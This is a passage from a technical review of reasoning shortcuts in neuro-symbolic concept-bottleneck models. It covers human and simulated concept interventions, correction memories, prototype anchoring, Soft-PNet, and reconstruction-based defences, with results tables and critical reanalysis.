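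Corrections did the most harm when the training annotations were automatic. With concepts labelled by CLIP, the standard model's accuracy was 71.9% without corrections. One perfect correction per robot lowered it to 60.8%, and correcting everything lowered it to 53.6%. Rounding the model's own concept scores to 0 or 1 caused a similar drop, so the loss came from discarding extra information in the scores, not from the corrected values.

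A second task in the benchmark measures how much work interventions save. The model checks whether a completed Sudoku board is valid, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. When its prediction is uncertain, a person checks some or all of the concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues calculate the work saved as the share of boards the model decides minus the average share of concepts checked. At a target accuracy of 99% on clear images, the standard model saved 79.8% of the work with no checks, 81.9% with up to three per uncertain board and 74.5% with all 27. The last figure is lower because the extra checks added more work than they saved.

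### When the label doesn't respond

An intervention is useful only if the label depends on the corrected concept. Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) tested this in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* by feeding in correct and deliberately wrong concept values on datasets of birds, animals and faces. On the bird dataset, the concept embedding model gained less from correct values than the standard model. It also lost less from wrong values than a version of the standard model trained to keep the evidence for each concept together. The pattern was similar on the other two datasets, but each result comes from a single training run.

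A quick test is to reverse every concept value. If the predicted labels barely change, the model is relying on something other than the concepts, and correcting the concepts won't help much. *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations* (2025) likewise reports that existing designs made poor use of corrections, and attributes this to irrelevant information in the concept representations. Its own design approached 100% label accuracy when a simulated reviewer corrected most of the concepts.

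A responsive model can still have a reasoning shortcut. DeepProbLog computes the label from the concepts and K alone, so it responds fully to every correction. When two concept errors compensate for each other, correcting only one therefore makes the label wrong, whereas a model that ignored its concepts would have kept the right label.

### Interventions by real people

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) replaced the simulated reviewer with people in two studies. In the first, 12 participants with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a concept bottleneck model. They could move a slider for each concept and see the model's diagnosis change. In the second, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves, and half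 of the participants had the sliders.

Seven of the 12 dermatology participants made a total of 93 interventions, of which 14 changed the model's diagnosis. Participants who intervened were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the blackjack study, 23 of the 52 people with sliders used them, again with no significant gain in accuracy.

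The interventions often made the concepts more accurate, but the model's labels mostly didn't improve. Furby and colleagues conclude that people tended to adjust concepts that the model gave little weight. The main exception was a blackjack model that the researchers had deliberately made less accurate. Its accuracy stayed the same or rose when people corrected its concepts.

The dermatology participants may also have trusted the model too much. It was right on 70% of the images, but participants agreed with it 81.8% of the time when they did not intervene. When they did intervene, they agreed with its original diagnosis 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues take this as evidence that interventions help people judge when to trust the model. Another possible explanation is that participants used the sliders when they already disagreed with the model. If so, they would rarely use them when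 the diagnosis was right but the concepts were wrong.

In the blackjack study, people intervened less over time when the concepts were right, but kept making about two interventions per sample when the concepts were wrong. They could evidently recognise the errors, at least for concepts as easy to check as the total of a hand of cards. Furby and colleagues also cite a recommender system whose accuracy improved by 20–47% when users edited the concepts behind its suggestions.

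### Reusing corrections

Since an intervention fixes only one prediction, people may have to make the same correction many times. In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023) added a memory that stores each correction with the network's internal encoding of the input. For each new input, the program finds the nearest stored encoding and applies its correction only if that encoding lies within a set distance.

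The researchers simulated the corrections with dataset annotations and compared the memory with fine-tuning (further training) on the same corrected examples. The table gives label accuracy.

| Task | Original model | With memory | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species, with altered copies of corrected images | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Odd or even digit, one digit rare in training | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
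| Odd or even digit, misleading colours in training | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

The memory helped on all three tasks, but fine-tuning did better on two of them. However, the memory needs no further training, and people can inspect it and delete a bad correction. It was accurate on the inputs it changed. On the bird task, it raised accuracy on those images from 5.0% to 88.7%.

However, the memory can't collect the corrections that matter most for reasoning shortcuts, because it stores an input only if the label was wrong and the concepts were poor. In the odd-or-even task, a model that reads a 9 as a 7 still answers "odd", so this error never enters the memory. Steinmann and colleagues also choose the distance limit by checking that reused corrections don't lower label accuracy, which doesn't measure whether they repair the concepts behind a correct label.

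Simply storing the right answers could also create new errors. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights may encode the two similarly. If a reviewer changes "red light" to "pedestrian" in one frame, the program could then make the same change in a frame with a real red light.

### Feedback that retrains the model

With retraining, one correction can affect every later prediction. Suppose a model that reads each digit separately has the MNIST-EvenOdd shortcut above, and a reviewer labels one of its misread 2s. Like the labelled 4 in the earlier experiments, this label should fix all the even digits and cut the number of maps that fit from 36 to 6.

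The reviewer has to supply the right value to get this benefit. A reviewer who says only "this 2 is not a 5" rules out one of the six ways to read the even digits, so 30 maps remain. Even with the right value, training may not reach the result expected from the count, as those experiments showed.

In explanatory interactive learning, people correct the model's reasons instead of its concept values. The model outputs a prediction and an explanation, a person marks the parts of the explanation that are wrong, and the developer retrains the model with a penalty for relying on them. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) applied this to a neuro-symbolic model that first identifies the objects in an image and their properties.

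Stammer and colleagues tested their method on CLEVR-Hans, a dataset of generated scenes with deliberately misleading patterns. Suppose the true rule for a class is "contains a large cube", and every large cube in that class's training images happens to be grey. A model can learn to look for grey, and it will then fail on cubes of other colours. A person can correct this by stating a rule such as "colour is irrelevant to this class", which can cover many images. Marking grey pixels would not work well, because the cube itself is grey. Stammer and colleagues used this kind of rule to retrain the model to rely on better reasons.

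Part-prototype networks allow similar feedback through pictures. These networks classify an image by comparing its parts with parts they learned in training, such as a patch of a bird's wing. (These learned parts differ from prototypes that average a concept's labelled examples.) *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) introduces ProtoPDebug, which works in rounds:

1. The program shows a person each learned part, together with training images that match it strongly.
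2. The person clicks on any match that looks irrelevant, such as a patch of background.
3. The program cuts out that region and uses it to correct the network, and then the next round begins.

Judging a model's learned parts takes less work than marking irrelevant pixels in every image, because one judgement about a part replaces several about individual images. This works because an irrelevant pattern can affect the label only if one of the learned parts responds to it.

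Neither method targets reasoning shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues note in their survey that explanatory interactive learning deals with misleading correlations in the data, whereas reasoning shortcuts come from concepts with the wrong meaning. Suppose a car stops for a pedestrian but gives "red light" as its explanation. A red light is a legitimate reason to stop under K, so telling the model to ignore red lights would be wrong. The reviewer has to say that the image contains no red light, which is an ordinary concept annotation.

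ProtoPDebug's way of displaying concepts could still help reviewers find shortcuts. A developer could show them a random sample of the frames in which the network predicts a red light, whether or not the label was right. If half of those frames showed only a pedestrian, a sample of ten would almost certainly reveal the problem. Reviewing each concept this way avoids the bias towards wrong answers.

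### Editing the vocabulary or the rules

People can also correct a system by changing the concepts it may use. In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model generates a vocabulary of objects, properties and actions for a small set of example images. A search program then combines these into a logical rule that separates the positive examples from the negative ones. Because the vocabulary is a list of words, a person can edit it and run the search again without retraining anything.

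On three tasks from CLEVR-Hans, the researchers noticed that programs built with the model Qwen3-VL sometimes treated "red" and "gold" as relevant when they were not. Removing these two words raised accuracy by 13.3 points. Programs built with another model, InternVL3, seldom used object size, although the true rules depended on it. Adding functions that check each object's size relative to the others raised accuracy from below 75% to 96%.

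These are large gains for very little feedback, but the person had to recognise which properties were irrelevant or missing. The edits also change only which concepts a rule can use. If the vision-language model labels some gold objects "yellow", removing "gold" from the list won't correct those labels.

Editing can also make later corrections less useful. In the robot benchmark, Skirzyński and colleagues forced the final layer to give no weight to knees, which the model couldn't detect. This raised accuracy before any corrections. But correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the original model, because a person's answer about knees no longer had any effect.

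### Human error and untested cases

Most of these methods assume that people's corrections are right. Steinmann and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a malicious user could add false corrections to the memory. They also cite evidence that people lose focus when they give the same feedback repeatedly. Fatigue would be a particular problem when people check the concepts behind right answers, since a reviewer might go through dozens of cases before finding one with wrong concepts.

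Some concepts have no clear correct value. In 45 of the 93 interventions in the dermatology study, participants moved a slider to an intermediate value or changed the same concept more than once, either because they were unsure or to see how the model would react. An interface that accepts only "yes" or "no" would record an unsure participant's guess as a fact, and retraining on it would teach the model that guess.

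The largest gap in the evidence is that none of the experiments measured what happens when people correct a model known to have taken a reasoning shortcut. Apart from Furby and colleagues' two studies and the recommender system they cite, the intervention results above come from simulated reviewers. MNIST-EvenOdd would be a suitable test because the theory clearly predicts that, on familiar pairs of misread digits, label accuracy should fall sharply after one correction and recover after the second.

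## Anchoring concepts to a few examples with prototypes

After someone annotates or corrects one image, an ordinary network may still classify the next image of the same concept differently. With prototypes, the network recognises a concept by comparing new images with labelled ones. For example, it classifies an image as a 4 if the image resembles the labelled 4s more than the labelled examples of any other digit. A few labelled examples can then provide much of the benefit of dense annotation, provided that the network represents images of the same concept similarly.

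Andolfi and Giunchiglia presented this defence at NeurIPS 2025. Their prototypical NeSy predictor keeps K and the reasoning step of an existing predictor, such as DeepProbLog, and changes only the concept extractor.

### From labelled images to concept probabilities

The new extractor turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that act as the coordinates of a point. Each set of mutually exclusive concepts, such as the ten digits or the three shapes, has its own embedding network f. The method has four steps:

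1. Embed the anchor examples of each concept.
2. Average each concept's embeddings to get its prototype.
3. Embed a new input and convert its squared distances from the prototypes into probabilities.
4. Pass these probabilities to the reasoning step, which derives the label from them and K.

If concept c has n anchor examples, its prototype is

v_c = (1/n) · Σ over the anchor examples x of f(x).

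A new input with embedding z belongs to concept c with probability

p_c = exp(−‖z − v_c‖²) / Σ over k of exp(−‖z − v_k‖²),

where k runs over all concepts in the set. If an image's squared distance is 1 from the prototype of 4, 2 from that of 9 and much larger from the others, the image is a 4 with probability 0.73 and a 9 with probability 0.27.

Training combines two losses. For the first, the program repeatedly splits the anchor examples at random, computes prototypes from one part and penalises the network for misclassifying examples in the other. The second is the predictor's usual loss on the training labels and K. The program recalculates the prototypes as the network changes.

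If a concept has only one anchor, using it to build the prototype leaves no other image to classify. The published settings still use one image for each role, so the same image presumably fills both. Its distance from its own prototype is then zero, and the first loss only pushes the prototypes of different concepts apart.

### What a training step does to an embedding

Andolfi and Giunchiglia derived how the loss L on labels and rules changes an embedding z. Its gradient is

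∇L = 2 · Σ over c of (∂L/∂p_c) · p_c · (v_c − b), with b = Σ over k of p_k · v_k.

The centre of belief, b, is the average of the prototypes, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. Training moves the embedding z against the gradient, so a prototype attracts z if making its concept more probable would reduce the loss. The two factors in this attraction are how much the rules favour the concept and how probable the concept already is, which depends on how close z is to the prototype.

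Suppose a training example shows a 4 and a 6 with the label 10. For the first image, the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to 4 and 0.1 to 5. For the second, it assigns equal probabilities to 5 and 6. The readings "4, 6" and "5, 5" both fit the label, and the rules give equal support to 4 and 5 for the first image. But the factor p_c makes the weight on the prototype of 4 six times that on the prototype of 5, because the model already rates the image as more likely to be a 4.

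For DeepProbLog's loss, the formula simplifies, and training moves z in the direction b* − b, where b* is the centre of belief after conditioning on the label. In this example, the conditioned probabilities are 0.86 for 4 and 0.14 for 5. Similarly, with Semantic Loss, a prototype attracts the embedding if assuming that the rules hold makes its concept more probable.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia argue that ordinary networks lack this sensitivity to similarity, but their example overstates the difference. For a picture of a dog, they give errors for "dog", "cat", "duck" and "shark" of about 2.0, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.0005 with prototypes, and about 1.0 for all four in an ordinary network. The figures for the ordinary network apparently describe the error at its outputs, and passing that error back through a standard softmax layer also multiplies it by p_c. Expanding the squared distance shows that a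 prototype classifier is itself a softmax layer, with weights 2v_c and a constant term of −‖v_c‖².

A prototype layer computes its weights from labelled images, whereas an ordinary layer can learn any weights and so can classify every 4 as a 5 as easily as a 4. For a prototype layer to classify 4s as 5s, the network would have to place most 4s closer to the labelled 5 than to the labelled 4. This is possible, but harder for a network that gives similar images similar embeddings.

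### A guarantee that depends on clusters

Andolfi and Giunchiglia proved that, under certain assumptions, one labelled example per concept leaves as few deterministic shortcuts as dense annotation of the same concepts. Two of these assumptions are standard for counting shortcuts.

The third assumption is that concepts form separate clusters. After training, all images of a concept must lie closest to the same prototype, and no two concepts in a set may share one. The assumption still allows that prototype to belong to the wrong concept. But if all 4s lie closest to the same prototype, a model that reads one labelled 4 correctly will read every 4 correctly.

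In MNIST-EvenOdd, this assumption rules out 34 of the 35 shortcuts available to a model that reads digits separately, because those 34 merge digits. With the remaining shortcut, the model reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3, and reads 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 as 6, 8, 0, 2 and 4. A single labelled image of any digit rules it out.

Nothing in training ensures that the trained network satisfies this assumption. A single anchor always matches its own prototype, so a network could place that one image of a 4 correctly, classify every other 4 as a 5 and still fit all the training labels. Developers can test for this only by checking the model's concepts on other labelled images.

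The probability formula also assumes that concepts form clusters. Its probabilities would be correct if each concept formed a round cloud of points, all clouds had the same size and all concepts were equally common. Handwritten digits roughly fit this description. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues warn that prototypes are hard to define when concepts are entangled or have no clear visual form, and they recommend the method only where embeddings cluster.

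### Tests with one labelled image per concept

For MNIST-EvenOdd, Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled one randomly chosen image of each digit. For Kand-Logic, they labelled nine objects, one for each pair of shape and colour, so each shape and each colour had three labelled examples.

To check whether prototypes add anything beyond the labels, they also pretrained ordinary extractors on the anchors. These extractors received more than 150 altered copies of each anchor, such as shifted or rescaled ones, while the prototype models in the table used only the originals. The table gives F1(C), averaged over ten runs.

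| Task and predictor | No defence | Pretraining on augmented anchors | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, Semantic Loss | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, Logic Tensor Networks | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Kand-Logic, Semantic Loss | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Kand-Logic, Logic Tensor Networks | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

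With prototypes, concept collapse fell to zero in every reported result. On MNIST-EvenOdd, prototypes were far better than pretraining for all three predictors. On Kand-Logic, where instances of a concept such as a red square look much alike, pretraining was almost as good.

Ordinary networks can use the same anchors in other ways, some of which also work well. Repeating the pretraining before every epoch (one pass through the training data) raised F1(C) on MNIST-EvenOdd to 0.94 for Semantic Loss and 0.81 for DeepProbLog, but only to 0.19 for Logic Tensor Networks. Abductive learning, which trains the network on the concepts that best explain each label, reached 0.93 with augmented anchors. Only prototypes worked well with all the predictors that Andolfi and Giunchiglia combined them with.

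Prototype models were also less sensitive to the amount of data without concept labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia kept the anchors fixed and trained on 10% to 100% of the remaining MNIST-EvenOdd training set. The prototype models became more accurate and more stable with more data, whereas the scores of ordinary networks with the same anchors varied widely between runs.

With Semantic Loss, the prototypes improved the concepts but reduced label F1 from 0.99 to 0.74, although label accuracy was still 0.97. This is probably because F1 is averaged over classes. The training pairs have only three sums (6, 10 and 12). If the test pairs have the same three, and the model predicts each with an F1 of 0.98 but occasionally outputs one other sum, that sum scores 0 and the average over the four classes is about 0.74.

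### How much comes from reading concepts separately

The prototype models on Kand-Logic differ from standard predictors in two further ways. An object detector cuts out each object so that the extractor can process it alone, and separate networks identify its shape and colour. Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested these changes without prototypes, and the table gives their results for DeepProbLog.

| Extractor | Use of anchors | F1(C) | Label F1 |
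|---|---|---|---|
| Separate objects | None | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Separate objects, shapes and colours | None | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Separate objects | Pretraining | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Separate objects, shapes and colours | Pretraining | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Separate objects, shapes and colours | Prototypes | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Separate networks for shape and colour didn't help without anchors, but with pretraining they raised F1(C) from 0.58 to 0.91. Prototypes added only 0.03 more. Most of the improvement on this task therefore comes from combining a few labels with separate processing, which an ordinary network can also do. Separate processing can't explain the gains on MNIST-EvenOdd, because that task's shortcuts remain even when a model processes each digit separately.

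Prototypes made a larger difference to the labels on Kand-Logic, raising label F1 from 0.80 to 0.99. This is surprisingly high given the model's concept accuracy of 94%. If concept errors were independent, more than 40% of scenes would contain at least one misread object, and many of those errors would change the label. The remaining errors must mostly leave the label unchanged, so some may be remnants of a shortcut.

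### Weak results on street scenes

For BDD-OIA, Andolfi and Giunchiglia used annotations of all 21 concepts in 126 frames. This takes 2,646 yes-or-no judgements, less than 1% of the number needed to annotate the full training set. They tested only DeepProbLog, and every set-up below uses a separate network for each concept.

| Set-up on BDD-OIA | F1(C) | Cls(C) | Label accuracy | Label F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
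| No defence | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Pretraining on anchors | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Added loss on anchors | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Prototypes | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

Prototypes doubled F1(C), but only to 0.16, and label predictions got worse. The improvement in F1(C) is uncertain because it is smaller than the standard deviation of either score (0.13 without a defence and 0.15 with prototypes). The drop in collapse is clearer, and means that the model uses many more combinations of concepts. But with an F1(C) of 0.16, most of its positive concept predictions are wrong, or it misses most true occurrences, or both.

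In van Krieken and colleagues' experiments, BEARS and the neurosymbolic diffusion model both raised concept F1 on this dataset from 0.10 to 0.19 without any concept labels. This makes the gain from 126 annotated frames look small, but the set-ups differ, so it doesn't show that those methods are better.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia attribute the lower label scores to imbalanced data. Most concepts are absent from most frames, so a model that usually predicts "absent" gets many answers right. The prototype formula may make this problem worse, because it treats "present" and "absent" as equally likely from the start, regardless of how common a concept is.

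The dataset also violates the clustering assumption. The extractor receives one list of 2,048 numbers for the whole frame, so the prototype for "pedestrian" averages entire street scenes. The prototype for "no pedestrian" averages scenes that may share nothing except the absence of a pedestrian.

The annotations add to the difficulty. Andolfi and Giunchiglia show two frames with pedestrians crossing the road. The annotators marked "pedestrian" in the frame where the pedestrians made the car stop, but not in the one where the car was also facing a red light. In another pair, a cyclist is labelled an obstacle in both frames but is far away in the second. Frames that look alike can have different concept labels, so clusters based on appearance cannot match them. The survey lists prototypes as preventing all shortcuts on digit arithmetic and coloured shapes but not on BDD-OIA.

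Finding anchors for rare concepts also takes work that the number of annotated frames doesn't reflect. The researchers drew at least six positive examples of each concept from existing annotations. The rarest concept occurs in 0.6% of the training frames, so someone starting without annotations would have to look through almost 1,000 frames to find six examples.

### Concepts without a labelled example

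Sometimes developers have no example of a concept. The method can still give it a prototype if at least two other concepts in the same set have anchors. The program averages the known prototypes and adds random noise:

v_new = v̄ + ε, where ε is drawn from N(0, (R²/q) · I).

Here v̄ is the average of the known prototypes, R is the distance from v̄ to the farthest known prototype, and N is a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction. A chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom per embedding dimension falls below the constant q with probability p. The new prototype therefore lies within distance R of v̄ with probability p, which Andolfi and Giunchiglia normally set to 0.99.

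The prototype's starting position contains no information about what the concept looks like. It only keeps the prototype close enough for the network to assign some images to it. If the prototype started far away, the network might assign those images to other concepts that also satisfy the rules. Training on labels then has to move the right images towards the prototype. For example, if 8 has an anchor and 2 does not, training on pairs of 2 and 8 with the label 10 moves images of 2 towards the prototype for 2.

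On Kand-Logic, leaving even one concept without an anchor made results considerably worse. The shape and colour sets each contain three concepts and need two anchored ones, so "two unlabelled" means one shape and one colour.

| F1(C) on Kand-Logic | All concepts labelled | One unlabelled | Two unlabelled | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Semantic Loss | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
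| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.22 |

These results are evidence against the clustering assumption. If every shape formed its own cluster and the model classified squares and circles correctly, triangles would have to go to the only remaining prototype. F1(C) should then stay near 0.94 without a labelled triangle, but it dropped to 0.65, so the network did not form the required clusters around the randomly placed prototype. On MNIST-EvenOdd, labelling only two of the ten digits gave better concepts than no defence, and accuracy rose with every additional labelled digit.

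Where the program places the new prototypes also matters. Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.99 for p on MNIST-EvenOdd with Semantic Loss. Concept scores improved as p increased, with the largest differences when four digits had no labels. The embeddings in this task have 64 numbers, so the typical distance from the average is about 0.83 R for p = 0.99 and 1.09 R for p = 0.2. Placing the new prototypes about 30% farther out was enough to lower the concept scores. Labelling one image of each missing concept is much safer whenever an example exists.

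### Searching for solutions that fit the rules

Instead of computing a loss over all the concept combinations that fit a label, a program can sample some of them and train the network to predict those. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Softened Symbol Grounding for Neuro-symbolic Systems*, developed a method of this kind. For an input x with label y, it gives each combination c that fits y a weight of

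Q(c) ∝ p(c | x)^(1/γ),

and gives all other combinations a weight of zero. The temperature γ controls how strongly the program favours the network's current best guess. At a high temperature, all fitting combinations have similar weights, and near zero the most probable one gets almost all the weight. Training starts with a high temperature and gradually lowers it, so the network doesn't commit to a poor reading too early. Li and colleagues proved that a constant temperature of 1 gives training equivalent to that of DeepProbLog and Semantic Loss.

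The program samples combinations with a random walk, which can get stuck. For example, suppose a handwritten formula with the result 42 is read as 4 × 9 + 3 + 3. Changing any one symbol gives a different result, so the walk can't move one symbol at a time. The program sets aside the first and last digits, changes the 9 to an 8 and uses a logic solver to fill the gaps, which gives 4 × 8 + 3 + 7. It always accepts the new combination if the network finds it more probable, and otherwise does so with a probability that falls as the temperature falls.

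On formulas with seven symbols, softened grounding recognised up to 98.6% of the symbols and calculated 90.7% of the results correctly. A sampled version of the standard loss reached 70.5% and 8.4%. But softened grounding is designed to escape solutions that fit the labels poorly, and a reasoning shortcut fits them perfectly. In a 4 × 4 Sudoku, swapping digits consistently across a valid board always gives another valid board. A network that reads each cell separately can therefore label the four digits in 24 ways, 23 of them wrong, and searching through valid boards cannot identify the right one.

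### Soft-PNet

In September 2026, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, combined this search with prototypes. Their method, Soft-PNet, uses one labelled image per concept to decide which of the fitting combinations is most plausible:

1. Before training, generate a cache of concept combinations that satisfy the rules.
2. For each training example, select up to K candidates that fit its label and have the highest probability according to the prototypes. (K here is a number, 20 or 100 depending on the task, and not the prior knowledge.)
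3. During training, update the candidates with a random walk like the one above.
4. Weight the candidates by their prototype probabilities, adjusted by the temperature, and add up the weights for each concept value.
5. Train the network to predict these totals, with the usual anchor loss as a second term.

Suppose two images show a 2 and an 8, and the pair has the label 10. The prototypes give "2, 8" a probability of 0.3 and "3, 7" a probability of 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the target for the first image is a 2 with probability 0.75 and a 3 with probability 0.25. At a temperature of 0.5, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1.

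If t_i(v) is the target probability that concept i has value v, and p_i(v) is the network's prediction, the full loss is

L = L_anchors + λ · Σ over i and v of t_i(v) · log(t_i(v) / p_i(v)),

summed over the training examples. This formula doesn't contain K, because the candidates already satisfy it. Galván-López and colleagues present this as an end to designing a new loss for every task. Some of that work moves elsewhere, however. Developers still need a way to generate solutions and move between them for each task, and the temperature and λ also vary. For Sudoku and Kand-Logic, they need a procedure that turns valid examples into invalid ones as well.

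The table compares Soft-PNet with reruns of both earlier methods, and the results are again averaged over ten runs. Each test pair in MNIST-EvenOdd combines an even digit with an odd one, unlike the training pairs. In the Sudoku task, the label is whether a completed board is valid, and half of the boards are valid.

| Task | Method | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
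| MNIST-EvenOdd | Softened grounding | 27.3% | 5.1% | – |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Prototypes with Semantic Loss | 85.4% | 73.8% | 70.2 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Soft-PNet | 96.4% | 93.0% | 60.2 |
| Sudoku | Softened grounding | 31.8% | 75.8% | – |
| Sudoku | Prototypes with Semantic Loss | 98.8% | 91.2% | 43.4 |
| Sudoku | Soft-PNet | 98.6% | 89.8% | 21.5 |
| Kand-Logic | Prototypes with Semantic Loss | 91.5% | 83.8% | 89.8 |
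| Kand-Logic | Soft-PNet | 90.3% | 81.6% | 76.5 |

Softened grounding learned shortcuts, as expected without concept labels. Its digit accuracy on Sudoku was close to the 25% that a random relabelling would score on average. Li and colleagues reported 91% to 94% on Sudoku with the same number of training boards, but they evidently used a different test, because several of their baselines scored 0%, and a model that called every board invalid would score 50% on the newer test.

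Soft-PNet was faster than the earlier prototype method on all three tasks but more accurate only on MNIST-EvenOdd. The search probably doesn't explain the higher accuracy there, because at most nine pairs of digits fit any training sum and the search has room for 20 candidates. With all pairs included and a temperature of 1, Soft-PNet's second loss term would have the same gradient as DeepProbLog's loss. For MNIST-EvenOdd, the researchers instead trained the network on the single most probable pair. This sharper target may have helped, as may differences in tuning.

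### Removing parts of Soft-PNet

Galván-López and colleagues removed one component at a time on the Sudoku task.

| Version of Soft-PNet | Digit accuracy | Board accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 98.6% | 89.8% |
| Candidates scored without anchors | 90.0% | 59.9% |
| One candidate per example | 73.0% | 50.6% |
| Simple changes to single cells instead of the structured walk | 98.5% | 88.9% |

The paper describes removing the anchors as the most damaging change, but keeping only one candidate hurt both scores more. Removing the anchors also can't have removed all the information from the labelled images, because the network still read 90% of the digits correctly. Without that information, it would have had no reason to prefer the correct digits over the other 23 relabellings. The information probably came from the anchor loss, which this version apparently kept.

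Random digit errors account for nearly all the differences in board accuracy. A model with 90% digit accuracy reads all 16 cells correctly about 18% of the time. If it rejects every invalid board and every valid board it misreads, it labels about 59% of boards correctly. The same calculation gives 90% for the complete method and 50% for a single candidate, both very close to the measured scores. Softened grounding had much worse digit accuracy but classified more boards correctly than either of the two weakest versions, because a model that relabels digits consistently still recognises valid boards.

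### When the cache is incomplete

The cache for MNIST-EvenOdd contains all 100 pairs of digits, and the Sudoku cache contains all 288 valid boards. Kand-Logic has about 387 million possible scenes, so the researchers could store only a sample of those that satisfy the rules. If the true combination is missing from the candidates, every candidate has at least one wrong concept.

The program first draws 20,000 candidates for each scene and keeps the best 20. By a rough calculation, those 20 would typically match about 13 of the true scene's 18 shapes and colours if the draws were random and the prototypes ranked them perfectly. The random walk can then improve them by changing one attribute at a time. This worked on Kand-Logic, where the prototypes were reliable and a program could quickly check whether a change kept the scene valid. Galván-López and colleagues acknowledge that a poor cache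 limits the quality of the concepts, especially when solutions are irregular or hard to reach from one another.

They leave testing on BDD-OIA to future work. The dataset's 21 yes-or-no concepts have at most about 2.1 million combinations, and K rules out more than half of them, so a large cache would be feasible. But Soft-PNet ranks candidates by distance from prototypes, just as the earlier method classifies images. If frames with pedestrians don't cluster, the ranking will be unreliable even with a complete cache.

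### Why the rerun scored lower

The rerun of prototypes with Semantic Loss on MNIST-EvenOdd gave much worse and more variable results than the original experiment. Both used ten runs, ten epochs, the same learning rate and the same type of embedding network, but other parts of the set-up differed.

| | Andolfi and Giunchiglia | Galván-López and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | One random image per digit | First image of each digit in the training data |
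| Altered copies per anchor | None | 3 |
| Batch size | 32 | 64 |
| Test pairs | Apparently the same combinations as in training | Only combinations absent from training |
| Digit accuracy | 98% ± 1 | 85.4% ± 17.2 |
| Label accuracy | 97% ± 1 | 73.8% ± 29.8 |

Andolfi and Giunchiglia's scores suggest that their test pairs were familiar, although they also describe the pairs as unfamiliar. In one of their comparisons, a DeepProbLog model with an entropy term read only 1% of the digits correctly but got 99% of the sums right. On pairs of an even and an odd digit, the errors of such a shortcut would cancel at most about half the time.

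The harder test can explain much of the gap in label accuracy, since a model with a shortcut gets familiar sums right and most unfamiliar ones wrong. It can't explain much of the gap in digit accuracy. The network reads each digit separately, so its reading of an image of a 4 doesn't depend on the other digit, and the change of test could affect digit accuracy only through the mix of digits. The digits 0, 2, 5 and 7 make up a quarter of the digits in the training combinations, compared with 40% if all ten are equally common. A model that has trouble with those four would score lower on the new test, but this alone is unlikely to account for a 13-point gap.

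Runs that ended in shortcuts are a more likely cause, and Galván-López and colleagues attribute the large deviation to them. Eight runs with 94% of digits correct and two with 51% would give about the reported average and spread. The lower score is plausible for a shortcut, because a model that misreads all the even digits but no odd ones would score about 50%. The choice of anchors may also have contributed, because a single unusual image can misplace a whole concept. The weight of the rule loss, which Andolfi and Giunchiglia set to 10 for Semantic Loss, may have contributed too.

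The two experiments agree closely on Kand-Logic, where concept accuracy was 92% in the original and 91.5% in the rerun. Their results differ in how reliably the method trains on MNIST-EvenOdd. Repeating the original experiment with several sets of anchors, and publishing every run's score, would show whether the anchors or the training settings caused the failures.

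## Defences that need no concept labels, alone and combined

Several defences need no concept labels, unlike prototypes, which need at least a few labelled images. Some change the training objective or the network, and others give the model extra tasks or rules. In the running digit-addition task, where a model learns from the pairs 4 and 5 (labelled 9) and 3 and 2 (labelled 5), most of these defences reduce the number of shortcuts, but none removes all 59 by itself.

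### Penalties for merging concepts

Reconstruction adds a decoder, a second network that tries to redraw the input from the predicted concepts. The extractor also outputs some style variables, which describe details such as handwriting and play no part in the rules. If a model reads both 4 and 3 as "3", the decoder can't tell which digit to draw, and its errors raise the training loss. In the count, a map α must now also satisfy

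α(g) ≠ α(g′) for any two different combinations g and g′ in the training data.

Of the 60 maps that fit the two sums, 24 merge digits. Reconstruction rules those out and leaves 36, which are the correct map and 35 of the 59 shortcuts. One of the remaining shortcuts reads 4, 5, 3 and 2 as 3, 6, 1 and 4. The four readings are all different, so the decoder learns to draw a 4 whenever it receives a "3".

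This count assumes that the decoder draws each digit from that digit's reading alone. A decoder that receives both readings could use each one to help identify the other digit. It would draw a 4 for the "3" in "3, 6" and a 3 for the "3" in "3, 2". The two training pairs have different sums, so a model that fits the labels never gives them the same pair of readings, and such a decoder would remove no shortcuts.

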